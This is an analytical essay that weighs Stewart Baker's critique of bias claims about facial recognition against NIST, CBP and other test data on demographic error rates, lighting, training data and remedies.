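# Stewart Baker's Critique of Bias Claims About Facial Recognition

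## What did Baker argue, and why did he think it mattered?

Face recognition is software that judges whether two photos show the same person. It unlocks phones, checks travellers against their passports and searches police mugshots for a suspect. Researchers, journalists and civil liberties groups have reported for years that it makes more mistakes with women and racial minorities, and several American cities and states have restricted its use. Stewart Baker, a Washington lawyer, thinks these reports are mostly out of date and the restrictions are a harmful mistake. He made his case in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, published on 2 February 2022 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security.

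Baker had been general counsel of the National Security Agency and was later the first assistant secretary for policy at the Department of Homeland Security, where he stayed for three and a half years. He relies on the experience of two of the department's agencies, the Transportation Security Administration and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and writes that he knows both well. They work at airports and borders, where a traveller stands still in front of a good camera. Police searches are different, and much of the dispute is about how far the experience at airports and borders applies to them.

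### How face recognition works

The software reduces each photo to a template, a set of numbers that describes the face, and compares two templates to produce a similarity score. The more alike the faces look, the higher the score. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold, and any pair that scores at or above it counts as a match. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.80. If two photos of one woman, taken ten years apart, score 0.75, the system fails to link them. This is called a missed match. The system can also make a false match, as it would if photos of two sisters scored 0.82. Raising the threshold to 0.85 prevents the sisters' false match, but more people will then fail to match their own photos.

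The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests the algorithms developers send it, explains these ideas in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). NIST warns against reading a similarity score as the probability of a match. Developers choose their own scales, and some run from 0 to 1 while others run from 300 to 10,000. A system normally applies one threshold to everybody because it cannot adjust the threshold for the person in the photo. So the same algorithm can produce more false matches in one group and more missed matches in another. NIST calls such a gap a demographic differential, and prefers the term to "bias", which has too many meanings.

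A one-to-one check compares a face with a single claimed identity, as at passport control. A one-to-many search compares a face with every photo in a database. Searching is harder because every stranger in the database has to score below the match threshold. If one in a million comparisons between strangers produces a false match, a search of 12 million mugshots will return about twelve false matches on average. For police investigations after a crime, NIST also describes searches that use no threshold and return a ranked list of the most similar faces for a human to review. The list includes people even when the culprit is not in the database.

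### The 2012 study

Baker starts by conceding that face recognition often did worse with women and minorities a decade earlier. He traces the belief that it is irretrievably racist to one study from that period, Klare, Burge and colleagues' *Face Recognition Performance* (2012), which the engineering society IEEE published. He reports that the best commercial systems in it succeeded about 94.5 percent of the time with men, white people and the middle-aged, compared with 89.5 percent for women, 88.7 percent for Black people and 91.7 percent for the young.

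Klare and colleagues took 102,942 mugshots from a Florida sheriff's office, two for each person, and sorted them by sex, race and age. They ran three commercial algorithms on each group and measured how often each one matched a person's two photos, with the false match rate held at 0.1 percent. Baker's figures come from the most accurate of the three, system A below.

| Group | System A | System B | System C |
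|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 89.5% | 81.6% | 70.3% |
| Men | 94.4% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
| Black | 88.7% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| White | 94.4% | 89.0% | 79.8% |
| Hispanic | 95.7% | 90.7% | 87.3% |
| Aged 18–30 | 91.7% | 86.1% | 76.5% |
| Aged 30–50 | 94.6% | 89.1% | 80.7% |
| Aged 50–70 | 94.4% | 87.5% | 83.6% |

A gap of five or six points sounds modest. Counted in failures it is larger: even system A missed 11.3 percent of Black people against 5.6 percent of white people, which is twice as many. The Hispanic row is also awkward for Baker, who suggests that minorities fare worse because there are fewer of them to learn from. Hispanic people made up under 4 percent of the sheriff's records, and all three systems recognised them best. (The makers did not disclose what photos they had trained on, so the row is a puzzle for his explanation and no refutation of it.)

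The study examined causes in more detail than Baker's summary does. Klare and colleagues also tested two simple algorithms that required no training photos, and these too did worse with women and with Black people. They concluded that women were "inherently more difficult to recognize" and offered makeup as a possible reason. They then trained their own algorithm on different mixes of faces. When trained on equal numbers from each racial group, it matched 78.4 percent of Black people and 83.0 percent of white people. Training on Black faces alone raised the match rate for Black people to 80.2 percent.

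Because the researchers held the false match rate at the same level in every group, their comparison measures only differences in missed matches. Baker fairly relies on this later when he says that being hard to recognise does not obviously lead to a false arrest. But for the same reason, the study cannot show whether a system with one threshold for everybody would falsely match some groups more than others, and a false match is the error that puts the wrong person under suspicion.

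Klare and colleagues cite a 2002 NIST test that had already found women and younger people harder to recognise. In September 2026, Singal still described the demographic gaps as persistent in a trade press article, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

### A flaw to manage

Baker attributes the gaps to technical problems. Developers had too few minority faces to train on, and photographers used lighting and exposures that did not suit darker skin. Both problems can be fixed, and he takes NIST's report of "massive gains in accuracy" by 2018 and CBP's results at the border as proof that the fixes work. He argues that calling the problem racism misleads people about how likely it is to be solved, because racism "is rarely cured by a few technical tweaks."

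Part of this disagreement is about what "bias" means. Baker takes the word as a moral accusation. A critic who means only that error rates differ between groups can accept his whole account of the causes and still call the software biased until the rates converge.

Baker proposes handling any remaining gaps the way medicine handles differences between the sexes. Many drugs work somewhat better in men than in women, and nobody denounces them as sexist. Doctors ignore a small difference or change the dose. If a drug helps men but causes birth defects when pregnant women take it, it requires a prescription or carries a prominent warning on the label. He thinks we should likewise find out whether a difference in face recognition can hurt anyone, and then control the risk.

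Baker's comparison with drugs is a good one, but it doesn't quite support his conclusion. Prescription rules and warning labels are legal restrictions, and regulators require evidence of how a drug affects different patients before setting them. Someone who took the comparison seriously might well support laws on face recognition, if they were the right ones. Patients also take drugs for their own benefit, whereas a man picked out by a search because he resembles a suspect gets no benefit from it and no warning.

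Baker then argues that actual harm is rare and easy to prevent. He says that very few innocent people have been arrested over a false match, and that an officer can check a match by eye. He also says that the software reports a match only when it is highly probable, often 95 percent, but NIST rules out reading the scores this way. At a border or on a phone, he argues, the usual harm is a missed match, which for a traveller means answering a few extra questions.

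Baker concedes that CBP gives face recognition "the easiest of tests", a one-to-one check. He says one-to-many searches of mugshots may be less accurate, and may have more difficulty with darker skin because police have less control over lighting and exposure. These searches can lead to an arrest, so the concession covers the use that worries critics most. Baker also published a shorter version, *The false narrative about bias in face recognition*, on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. From that version he cut the remark about one-to-many searches, the 2012 figures, the passage on data and lighting, and the drug analogy, but he kept the charge of a false narrative and the warning about China and Russia.

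### What the bias story cost

Baker thinks the charge that face recognition is racist has done damage, first through legislation. Many cities and at least five states (Maine, Vermont, Virginia, Massachusetts and New York) had passed laws "banning or restricting" its use by state agencies, and he attributes these laws to "a moral panic."

The phrase "banning or restricting" covers very different things. A ban gives up whatever the technology has to offer, while a restriction might only require an officer to confirm a match before acting on it, as Baker himself recommends. His account of the motive is also only partly right. Biometric Update's *Moves to limit facial recognition reflect concerns, and maybe misconceptions about bias*, a trade-press article from the same month, agrees that fear of bias drove much of the state legislation. But it also describes a bill, just passed 30 to 0 by Alabama's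 Senate, that would require police to get a warrant before using face recognition for live surveillance or persistent tracking. That rule protects privacy and would make sense even if the software never erred. When the American Civil Liberties Union objected at the time to the tax authority's use of the identity-checking company ID.me, it cited unequal error rates along with two complaints that better accuracy would not address: people without webcams or good broadband would struggle to use the service, and a private firm would hold a mass of public data with too little oversight.

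The second consequence Baker describes is the retreat of large American companies. He says the accusations drove them "out of the market", but of his examples, as he describes them, only IBM's decision to drop its research amounts to a full exit. Facebook had ended its most prominent use of the technology, and Microsoft and Amazon had suspended sales only to law enforcement.

Baker's biggest claim is that the departures left the market mainly to Chinese and Russian companies, and that because of network effects the United States "may have permanently ceded" it to firms it cannot trust. He cites NIST's accuracy rankings as evidence. Chinese and Russian developers took the top six places in a one-to-one test in 2019 and dominated again in December 2021, when the best-placed American firm was Clearview AI, which several Western countries had penalised for its business practices.

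Baker described the one-to-one ranking correctly, and it stayed much the same for some time. Deep Glint of China led it in August 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. In June 2023, American developers held none of the first seven places and only two of the first twenty, according to the same outlet's *US facial recognition developers jockey for position in NIST accuracy testing*. The one-to-many ranking was already different before Baker wrote. Biometric Update reported that Idemia, a French company, came first in that test in March 2021.

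The rankings in both tests have changed since then. In July 2025 Paravision, a San Francisco company, ranked second in one-to-one comparisons of mugshots and among the top five in three one-to-many categories, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. QazSmartVision, which is neither Chinese nor Russian, led overall that month. In March 2026 ROC, another American developer, placed fourth on mugshots and fifth on border photos among more than 350 algorithms, according to *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. ROC's chief scientist, according to Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post 'best in the West' accuracy*, is Brendan Klare, lead author of the 2012 study.

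In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in every mugshot category of the one-to-many test, including a search of 12 million identities. A month later, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American newcomer, rose sharply in the one-to-many table, as Singal reported in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (2026).

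The success of newcomers is the strongest evidence against Baker's forecast. Network effects would give early leaders more customers, and therefore more data, until rivals could not catch up. Yet Viante, a Dubai developer, took first place in one of the one-to-one categories in July 2025 with a new algorithm, and TrueSight did something similar a year later. Singal's *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026) reports that the margins are shrinking as well. China remains competitive, with CloudWalk still among the most accurate developers in March 2026, but the permanent lead Baker forecast has not lasted five years.

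The evidence on both sides of this argument has a weakness, since NIST measures the accuracy of algorithms that developers choose to submit, not their sales. Kimery's *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit* (2026) gives a hint of who sells to Baker's old department. The agency's trial at Progreso uses systems from NEC of Japan, Paravision and a third supplier, AiFi. One trial can't describe the whole market, but this one gives little sign of American dependence on China or Russia.

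### Stealth quotas

In October 2022, Baker extended his critique to AI bias more broadly in *Stealth Quotas*, also published on the Volokh Conspiracy. He writes that he became interested in AI bias when he began studying the claims about face recognition, which he had found "largely outdated, false, or incomplete." He was already worried about quotas before the Lawfare essay. In June 2021, he predicted on *The Cyberlaw Podcast* that many people would see an industry report on AI bias as an attempt to impose quotas by stealth.

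Baker argued that a federal privacy bill and the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights both treated unequal outcomes between groups as a harm that somebody must remove. But machine learning systems give results without explanations, he said, so a developer cannot separate the fair causes of a disparity from the unfair ones. The developer can only train the system on invented data, or penalise it, until its output has the right proportions. Baker's example is an algorithm that predicts which university applicants will earn good grades. If it picks many Asian students and few from other minorities, the developer retrains it to pick fewer of the first and more of the second. He expected that the class would then do less well academically, individuals would lose places because of their race, and nobody would notice because the retraining happens before the university buys the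 product. In *Stealth Quotas Bite the Dust*, he later celebrated when the drafters of another bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, removed its provisions on algorithmic discrimination.

This fits face recognition poorly, whatever its merits for admissions or hiring. People disagree about what a fair share of university places would be, but whether two photos show the same woman is a question of fact. NIST tests algorithms on photos whose subjects it already knows, so it can check every result. A developer who closes the gap between groups by making fewer mistakes takes nothing from anyone and gives no group a quota of matches.

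The worry is partly justified, because two of NIST's summary measures are based on how even an algorithm's error rates are across groups, not how low they are. One of them divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, so a perfect score is 1. An algorithm that fails 1 percent of the time with both men and women scores 1. An algorithm that fails 0.1 percent of the time with men and 0.3 percent with women scores about 1.7, although it is better for everyone. A developer under pressure to look fair could, in principle, improve its score by getting worse at recognising men. But NIST prints each group's error rates beside the summary figure, so a buyer who read the whole row would see the higher error rate for men.

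## Do the government tests support his reading of the accuracy gaps?

Baker's claim that the gaps have become small rests on two government results, one from NIST and one from CBP. Both reflect real progress. But NIST's figure counts only missed matches, CBP's almost certainly does too, and neither agency sorted people by race to produce these figures. In a larger study in December 2019, NIST did compare people by race and birthplace, and it found the biggest gaps in false matches.

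### The results Baker cites

The error rate below 0.2 percent comes from Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (2018), NIST's test of 127 search algorithms. The researchers searched for people in a database of 12 million and counted how often the top match was not the right person. The best algorithm, from Microsoft, failed in 0.19 percent of searches when the database held several photos of many people, and in 0.45 percent when it held only one recent photo of each. These were one-to-many searches, which are harder than the one-to-one comparison made at passport control. In a database of 1.6 million, the best algorithm of 2018 missed about a twentieth as many people as the best of 2013.

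The 0.2 percent error rate applies only to searches for people who were in the database, with no threshold to exclude weak matches. When Grother and colleagues set a threshold so that only one in a thousand searches for an absent person produced a false match, three of the leading algorithms missed between 10.7 and 15.8 percent of the people they should have found. Baker says elsewhere in his essay that the software ignores weak matches, but in 2018 a police force searching 12 million mugshots could not exclude them this way and still get a 0.2 percent error rate.

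The choice has since become much easier. The Federation of American Scientists is a policy group, and its 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a system that missed about one person in 2,000 in a database of 1.6 million mugshots, at a threshold that allowed a false match in about one search in 300. Baker's optimism about overall accuracy has held up well.

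Baker's source only partly supports his claim about race. He writes that most of the remaining error came from ageing and injury, not from race or gender. The finding about ageing and injury comes from NIST, but Baker added the contrast with race and gender. Grother and colleagues excluded demographics from the test's scope and promised a separate report on them.

CBP's figures come from the department's August 2019 report to Congress. Baker reports that the error rate for women fell from 1.7 percent in 2017 to 0.2 percent in 2019. He doesn't say which error this is, but he quotes the report on gaps "in matching", which suggests that the rate counts travellers the system failed to match. The Congressional Research Service's *Biometric Entry-Exit System* (2020) puts CBP's false match rate at 0.0103 percent, or about one in 10,000, but doesn't break it down by group.

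Baker also describes CBP's check as one-to-one, which is mostly wrong. GAO, the Government Accountability Office, explained in 2020 that CBP usually builds a small database from a flight's passenger list and compares each traveller with everyone in it. CBP makes a one-to-one check when it has no passenger list or no photo on file. So CBP passed a slightly harder test than Baker describes. That test is still much easier than a mugshot search, because the software can confuse a traveller only with others on the same flight.

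CBP keeps no records of travellers' race, so it compared travellers by citizenship. Its privacy officer, Debra Danisek, acknowledged that the agency lacks the information to tell when skin colour causes a mismatch, according to Biometric Update's *CBP does not have data to assess racial bias in Biometric Exit*. Citizenship is a reasonable stand-in for race when the travellers are Nigerian or Japanese, but it puts Black and white Americans in one group, and the American dispute is largely about the difference in accuracy between them.

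Whether the gap is "negligible" also depends on how it is measured. The security news site HSToday reported that a later assessment of CBP's system found match rates between 98.1 and 99.6 percent for travellers from different parts of the world. Most people would call that difference of 1.5 percentage points small. But the system failed to match 1.9 percent of travellers from one region, nearly five times the 0.4 percent it failed to match from another.

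Match rates leave out anyone the camera failed to photograph, so they don't show whether cameras fail more often with some groups. GAO reported that in CBP's operational test of May and June 2019, the system met its accuracy requirements but missed its goal of photographing 97 percent of the foreign travellers it covered.

The Department of Homeland Security has since produced better evidence on race. It tested the identity checks at airport security on volunteers who stated their own race, and found them more than 99 percent accurate overall. Black volunteers had the lowest success rate, 98 percent, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). This fits Baker's account of airports quite well, because the remaining gap is a percentage point or two and the people it affects have to show their documents to an officer.

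### NIST's demographic study

NIST's promised report appeared in December 2019, more than two years before Baker's essay, which quotes no figures from it. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were American mugshots, photos from applications for visas and immigration benefits, and pictures taken of travellers at the border. Only the mugshots had race recorded. For the other images, the researchers used country of birth as a proxy for race, and they included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration to make the proxy fair.

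The government testers applied one threshold to everybody, as real systems do, and counted both false matches and missed matches. Most academic studies, like the one from 2012, had instead held the false match rate equal across groups. With a fixed threshold, false match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

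In the immigration photos, people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest false match rates, and Eastern Europeans had the lowest. Several algorithms from China, however, did well on East Asian faces. Women's false match rates were usually two to five times men's, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

Missed matches followed a different pattern. At the border, where photos are worse, the algorithms missed matches more often for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. In the mugshots, which police take with standard equipment, they missed matches least often for Black people. Grother and colleagues warned that the mugshot result might have nothing to do with race, because the time between a person's two photos could differ by group. Yet in the same mugshots, Black and Asian people had elevated false match rates, and American Indians had the highest.

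A group can be easy to recognize and still have many false matches, which undermines Baker's argument that being "difficult to recognize" would not lead to more false arrests.

Suppose an algorithm gives somewhat higher scores to every pair of faces in one group, and the threshold is 0.80. Two photos of the same man in that group score 0.90, compared with 0.84 for a man in another group, so the system is less likely to miss him. But photos of two different men in the group score 0.82, compared with 0.76 in the other group, so the system declares a false match. The mugshot results for Black people fit this pattern of fewer misses and more false matches. Grother and colleagues cite an earlier study by the Florida Institute of Technology and its collaborators that found the same pattern. Baker's threshold doesn't protect against these false matches, because pairs of different people in the higher-scoring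 group exceed it more often.

In police searches that use no threshold, however, the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50. Grother and colleagues point out that gaps in the algorithm's false match rate are then immaterial. The error that matters is the human reviewer picking a wrong person from the list. Critics are therefore mistaken to apply NIST's ratios directly to these searches. Baker is also mistaken to count on the software to discard doubtful matches, because it fills the list however weak the matches are.

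### What favours Baker

Some of the 2019 findings give his reading considerable support. More accurate algorithms tended to have smaller gaps, and a few developers had submitted search algorithms whose false match gaps were too small to detect. Grother and colleagues name Idemia as one of these developers and also highlight NEC-3, by many measures the most accurate algorithm they had tested. These results mean that large gaps are not unavoidable.

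They also corrected a common mistake in the public discussion, much of which relied on two studies showing that software often misjudged the sex of Black women. Those studies tested face analysis, which guesses a trait from one photo, and not whether software could recognise anyone. Baker doesn't make this point, although it would be one of his better arguments.

Patrick Grother, the lead author, complained that interviewers would begin by telling him face recognition was biased, and that he had to ask which algorithm or system they meant. He argued in Biometric Update's *NIST's Patrick Grother on bias, biometrics evolution* that averages across algorithms are meaningless because a customer uses only one. His advice to customers was "Know your algorithm". The same advice applies to Baker, who also treats face recognition as a single thing when he calls it "very good and getting better".

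The most thorough defence of the technology is *The Critics Were Wrong*, published in January 2020 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. It uses NIST's data but covers only the most accurate algorithms, on the grounds that governments should buy no others. At thresholds that gave white men a false match rate of 0.01 percent (one in 10,000 comparisons), more than half of the 17 most accurate one-to-one algorithms had rates of 0.03 percent or lower for Black men, Asian men and white women. Another algorithm falsely matched American Indian women 13 times as often as white men, but the women's rate was only slightly above one in 10,000.

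ITIF also estimated what this might mean for police around San Diego, who ran 25,102 searches of 1.8 million mugshots in 2018. If half the people they searched for were in the database, and the threshold allowed one false match per thousand searches for the other half, NEC-3 would have produced about 13 false matches and missed about 33 true ones that year. The estimate assumes the San Diego photos were as good as NIST's.

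ITIF is right that a large ratio can describe a tiny difference and that the worst algorithms in the test were not serious products. But its comparison at 0.01 percent leaves out Black women, who belong to two groups with elevated rates. An algorithm can also be excellent overall and still be uneven across groups. Gerchick and Cagle, a data scientist and a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), point out from the same NIST study that NEC-2 falsely matched Black men more than three times as often as white men at various thresholds, though ITIF describes it as the best search algorithm in an earlier NIST report.

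### The gaps in 2025

NIST still publishes these comparisons. *FRTE Demographics*, with a table last updated in March 2025, tests one-to-one algorithms on pairs of strangers who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. The table covers fifty groups, formed from two sexes, five age groups and five regions. The photos are high-quality portraits, but NIST notes that false matches happen even in pristine images, mainly because the faces are alike.

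According to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the table, the top algorithm had a false match rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times as high, or about one in 42, which the federation rounds to one in 50.

The relative gap here is 358. The absolute gap, which is the difference between the two rates, is about 2.4 percentage points. If developers cut the algorithm's error rates a hundredfold for everyone, the absolute gap would shrink to about 0.024 points, but the relative gap would still be 358. Baker is thinking of absolute gaps when he says that errors due to race and gender are "small and getting smaller", while critics usually quote relative gaps.

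The number of comparisons determines which gap matters more. A phone compares few strangers' faces with its owner's, so a false match rate of one in 4,200 would hardly matter. A search makes thousands or millions of comparisons. The table below shows the expected number of false matches in a search of 10,000 people from the same group as the person being searched for, before and after the hundredfold improvement.

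| Group | False match rate now | Expected in one search | Rate if 100 times lower | Expected in one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern European men, 35–50 | 1 in 15,000 | 0.7 | 1 in 1.5 million | 0.007 |
| West African women, over 65 | 1 in 42 | about 240 | 1 in 4,200 | 2.4 |

Even after the improvement, a typical search for one of the women would bring up two or three strangers, while a search for one of the men would almost never bring up any. This estimate is simplified because police would set a stricter threshold for a search than for a one-to-one check. NIST also cautions that some search algorithms do more than compare the photo with each face in turn, so only a separate test can measure their gaps.

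NIST runs such tests, and its December 2025 slides highlight one result in which East Asian women set off about 200 times as many false alarms as Eastern European women, and another in which West African women set off about 19 times as many. A larger group offers more chances for a false match, and the test database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. A rough correction for group size lowers the 200 to about 60 and raises the 19 to about 50. NIST also highlights a case in which no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so a careful buyer can avoid the worst gaps.

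There are good reasons not to take the largest ratios at face value. The figure of 358 compares two extremes out of fifty groups. When the federation compared all West Africans with all Eastern Europeans, the ratio for the top algorithm was about 17. Among the ten best algorithms it averaged 23, against 4.6 for women compared with men and 2.9 for people over 65 compared with those aged 20 to 35. (Grother would object to the averaging.)

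The Federation of American Scientists lists further problems. Small groups give noisy estimates, and dividing one noisy number by another makes the noise worse. Cameras, lighting and the quality of records differ between countries. If a visa office files a woman's photo under the wrong name, for example, an algorithm that correctly recognises her will appear to have made a false match. Results for West Africans are also an imperfect guide to results for Black Americans, whose ancestry is more mixed.

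Brendan Klare, ROC's chief scientist, told the federation that in practice his company finds a difference of about 1.5 times between racial groups. If that is typical, Baker is close to right about the size of the problem. Klare sees how the software performs for customers, and NIST does not. But he also sells the software, and the federation gives no data for his estimate, while NIST publishes its method and its results for every algorithm. His estimate is a reason to doubt that a ratio of 358 describes ordinary use, but it is not enough evidence to show that the true figure is 1.5.

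### From test photos to police photos

NIST's test photos are much better than those police often have. Gerchick and Cagle, who do not mention Baker, object to companies and legislators that treat a good NIST score as proof that police can use an algorithm safely. They argue that no laboratory has the particular database that a local force searches, or the full range of poor images that officers submit. A score can also overstate the system's accuracy in practice, because NIST may count a search as a success if the right person appears anywhere on a list of candidates, but an officer may pick somebody else from that list.

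This is a strong objection to Baker's use of the 0.2 percent figure, but it also applies to the critics' numbers. Grother and colleagues used no surveillance or internet images in 2019, so their ratios don't describe police searches of such images either. The ACLU's best-known test has a similar weakness. It found that Amazon's software falsely matched 28 members of Congress with people in mugshots, and that a disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. Amazon replied that the testers had used the default threshold of 80 percent, although it recommended 99 percent for police work, and that the racial make-up of the mugshot database could have skewed the result. The ACLU answered that a system with a dangerous default and little guidance is itself dangerous.

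A large collection of surveillance images that records who each person is and which groups they belong to would settle much of this, but nobody has one. The Federation of American Scientists reports that accuracy falls quickly as photos get worse. The best algorithm for mugshots missed about one person in 500 when comparing two mugshots, and about one in 30 when searching visa photos for a face from an airport-style kiosk, which is still easier than working with most surveillance footage. The federation also cites some evidence that the accuracy gaps between groups widen as the task gets harder.

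## Can better data and lighting close the gaps?

Baker blames the accuracy gaps on poor photos of darker skin and a shortage of minority faces to train on, and he expects developers to keep fixing both. Better lighting mainly reduces missed matches, but the widest gaps are in false matches. Baker's optimism therefore depends mostly on better training data, which can also reduce false matches, though researchers disagree about how much.

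### Lighting

If a camera under-exposes a dark-skinned woman's face, shadow hides details that her passport photo shows. The similarity score drops, and the system may miss the match. Over-exposing a pale face has the same effect. NIST adds that unless someone adjusts the camera for a very tall or very short person, it will photograph the face from a bad angle.

Grother and colleagues found signs of this in their 2019 study, where the algorithms missed Black people least often in mugshots but generally missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean most often in border photos. Police take mugshots to a standard meant to produce good pictures of people of every race, while border officers work in a hurry. The researchers saw that bright light behind the travellers had often left dark faces under-exposed in the border photos. They did not measure brightness, and they suspected that height might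 matter as well, so this explanation was likely but unproven. When they compared two good application photos of the same person, though, missed matches were so rare that differences between groups were hard to measure.

Findings from the Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory (IDSL), which tests biometric systems for the Department of Homeland Security, also support Baker. In testimony to Maryland's legislature, IDSL (2022) described its 2018 study of eleven commercial systems, in which it traced the differences in performance largely to how well the cameras photographed people with different skin tones.

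An airport can act on that finding by buying a better camera, but a detective has to use whatever camera filmed the robbery, and the differences between groups show most in bad photos. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian test in which people declared their own race, reports nearly perfect recognition of every group in easy and medium photos. In the hard photos, accuracy fell for everyone, and the software recognized white people most often and people of Asian or Indigenous descent least often.

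Better lighting does less to reduce false matches, because two similar faces may look just as alike in sharper photos. Grother showed in *Face Recognition* (2026), a set of conference slides, that even with good-quality portraits from immigration applications, one algorithm's false match rate for men aged 20 to 35 ranged from about one in 24,000 to one in 1,550, depending on where the men were born.

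Bad photography does cause some false matches. According to *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025), photos of two different people are more likely to match when both are under-exposed or both are over-exposed. Grother's slides show the same effect for very low resolution and for heads turned away from the camera. So better photos would spare some innocent people, but two experiments suggest they would not close the gap between groups:

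- *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) describes what happens when researchers squeeze face photos into about a kilobyte. One format, JPEG 2000, badly widened the gaps in missed matches. The gap in false matches hardly moved: it ranged from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points with JPEG 2000 and from 1.1 to 2.9 with no compression.
- *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) reports a test on artificial faces, which the researchers degraded to resemble police images. As the images got worse, the gaps in missed matches grew and the gaps in false matches shrank.

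Artificial faces are an imperfect substitute for real suspects. But if the second result holds for real photos, improving the images would widen the false match gap, even as it helped with missed matches.

### Training data

Developers train the software on pairs of photos. Training adjusts the network to raise the similarity score when both photos show the same person and to lower it when they show different people. If few of the photos show Korean women, the software gets little training in telling them apart, so it may give two strangers a high score. In an extreme example from the Federation of American Scientists, software trained on photos that included only one Black person would probably learn to treat dark skin as a sign of that person.

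There is good evidence that this happens. Older photo collections were badly skewed. Men appeared in 77.5 percent of the images in Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential collection built from news photos. The federation also cites a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did better on white faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces. That study did not separate false matches from missed ones. Grother and colleagues did in 2019, and found that the Chinese algorithms that did well on East Asian faces sometimes had lower false match rates on them than on white faces.

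This is the best evidence for Baker's view of the causes. Grother and colleagues tested every developer's algorithm on the same photos, so neither the lighting nor the faces can explain why some Chinese algorithms did well where others did badly. The difference must come from how the developers built them. They think training data is the likely reason, but allow that it could be something else in the development process. They ran the algorithms as submitted and trained none themselves, and companies rarely disclose which photos they train on.

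Experiments conflict on whether balanced training data would close the gaps, an idea that *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) calls speculation. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020) cites earlier work in which a balanced training set narrowed the gap between men and women. The federation reports other experiments in which balanced sets did not produce equal accuracy between the sexes or between races, and sometimes a less balanced set gave smaller gaps and better results. The 2012 study that Baker relies on also weakens his case here, since training on equal numbers from each racial group still left a gap of nearly five points between Black and white people.

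Including the same number of people from each group does not make the data equal in other ways. BUPT-Balancedface, a widely used training dataset, has 7,000 people in each of four groups: African, Asian, Indian and white. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) reports that the Asian and Indian faces tend to fill more of the picture than the others. In the photos researchers normally use for testing, faces from all four groups are about the size of the African and white training faces, so the Asian and Indian faces tend to be larger in training than in testing.

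Researchers still train on this collection. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) combines it with a new training method meant to reduce bias, which suggests the researchers do not expect balance alone to be enough. In *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness* (2024), software trained on 10,000 people from the collection, split equally among the groups, was less accurate by about 16 percent than software trained on a collection nobody had balanced. The two collections differ in other ways, so balance may not have been the cause, but a buyer would not want to give up that much accuracy for equal numbers.

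It is also unclear what a perfectly balanced collection would contain. The federation asks whether Chinese and Japanese people should count as one group or two, and where people of mixed race belong. Some causes may lie outside the training data. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) lists studies that trace part of the gaps to hairstyles and to features of particular facial regions.

### Other remedies

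An agency that buys face recognition cannot retrain it, but it can raise the threshold. In an example from Grother and colleagues, an agency will accept one false match in 5,000 comparisons and sets a threshold that achieves this for one group. A test then shows a rate of one in 1,000 for another group. If the agency raises the threshold until the second group's rate also falls to one in 5,000, the first group's rate drops below what the agency needed, and more people in both groups fail to match their own photos.

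Limiting false matches in a large search can mean missing many correct ones. When Grother and colleagues set one 2019 algorithm to make a false match in only one of every 10,000 searches for people who were not in the database, it missed half the people who were in it. They attribute this partly to twins and siblings, whose photos can score as high as two photos of one person.

Setting a different threshold for each group would avoid penalising everyone, but Grother and colleagues reject the idea. A passport could carry a code for its holder's group, but criminals would want to steal passports from any country whose passports had lower thresholds. The idea suits police searches even less, because a photo of an unknown suspect has no passport code to show the person's group.

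Border agencies could also scan irises. IDSL found that face recognition tends to score strangers of the same race, age and sex as more alike than other strangers. A 2019 study for the Department of Homeland Security found no such effect with irises, so a system that required both face and iris to match would make very few false matches in any group. Cameras that capture both have been sold for years. But photographing an iris from a distance is difficult and expensive, so this too would help Baker's old department far more than it would help the police.

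The most promising remedy is a search algorithm whose false match rate stays steady across groups. Many of the algorithms in the 2019 study produced about ten times as many false matches for Black women as for white men at a threshold that suited white men. Idemia's had similar rates for Black and white people of both sexes. Algorithms from Toshiba, Aware, Tevian and Real Networks also had stable rates that barely changed as the database grew.

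Stéphane Gentric presented Idemia's method at a NIST conference in November 2018. Grother and colleagues cite the talk for the idea of changing the cost function, the formula that sets how heavily each mistake counts during training. A developer could, for instance, make false matches count for more in the groups where they are common. This requires no new photos, so it is useful to a developer who cannot get more diverse ones.

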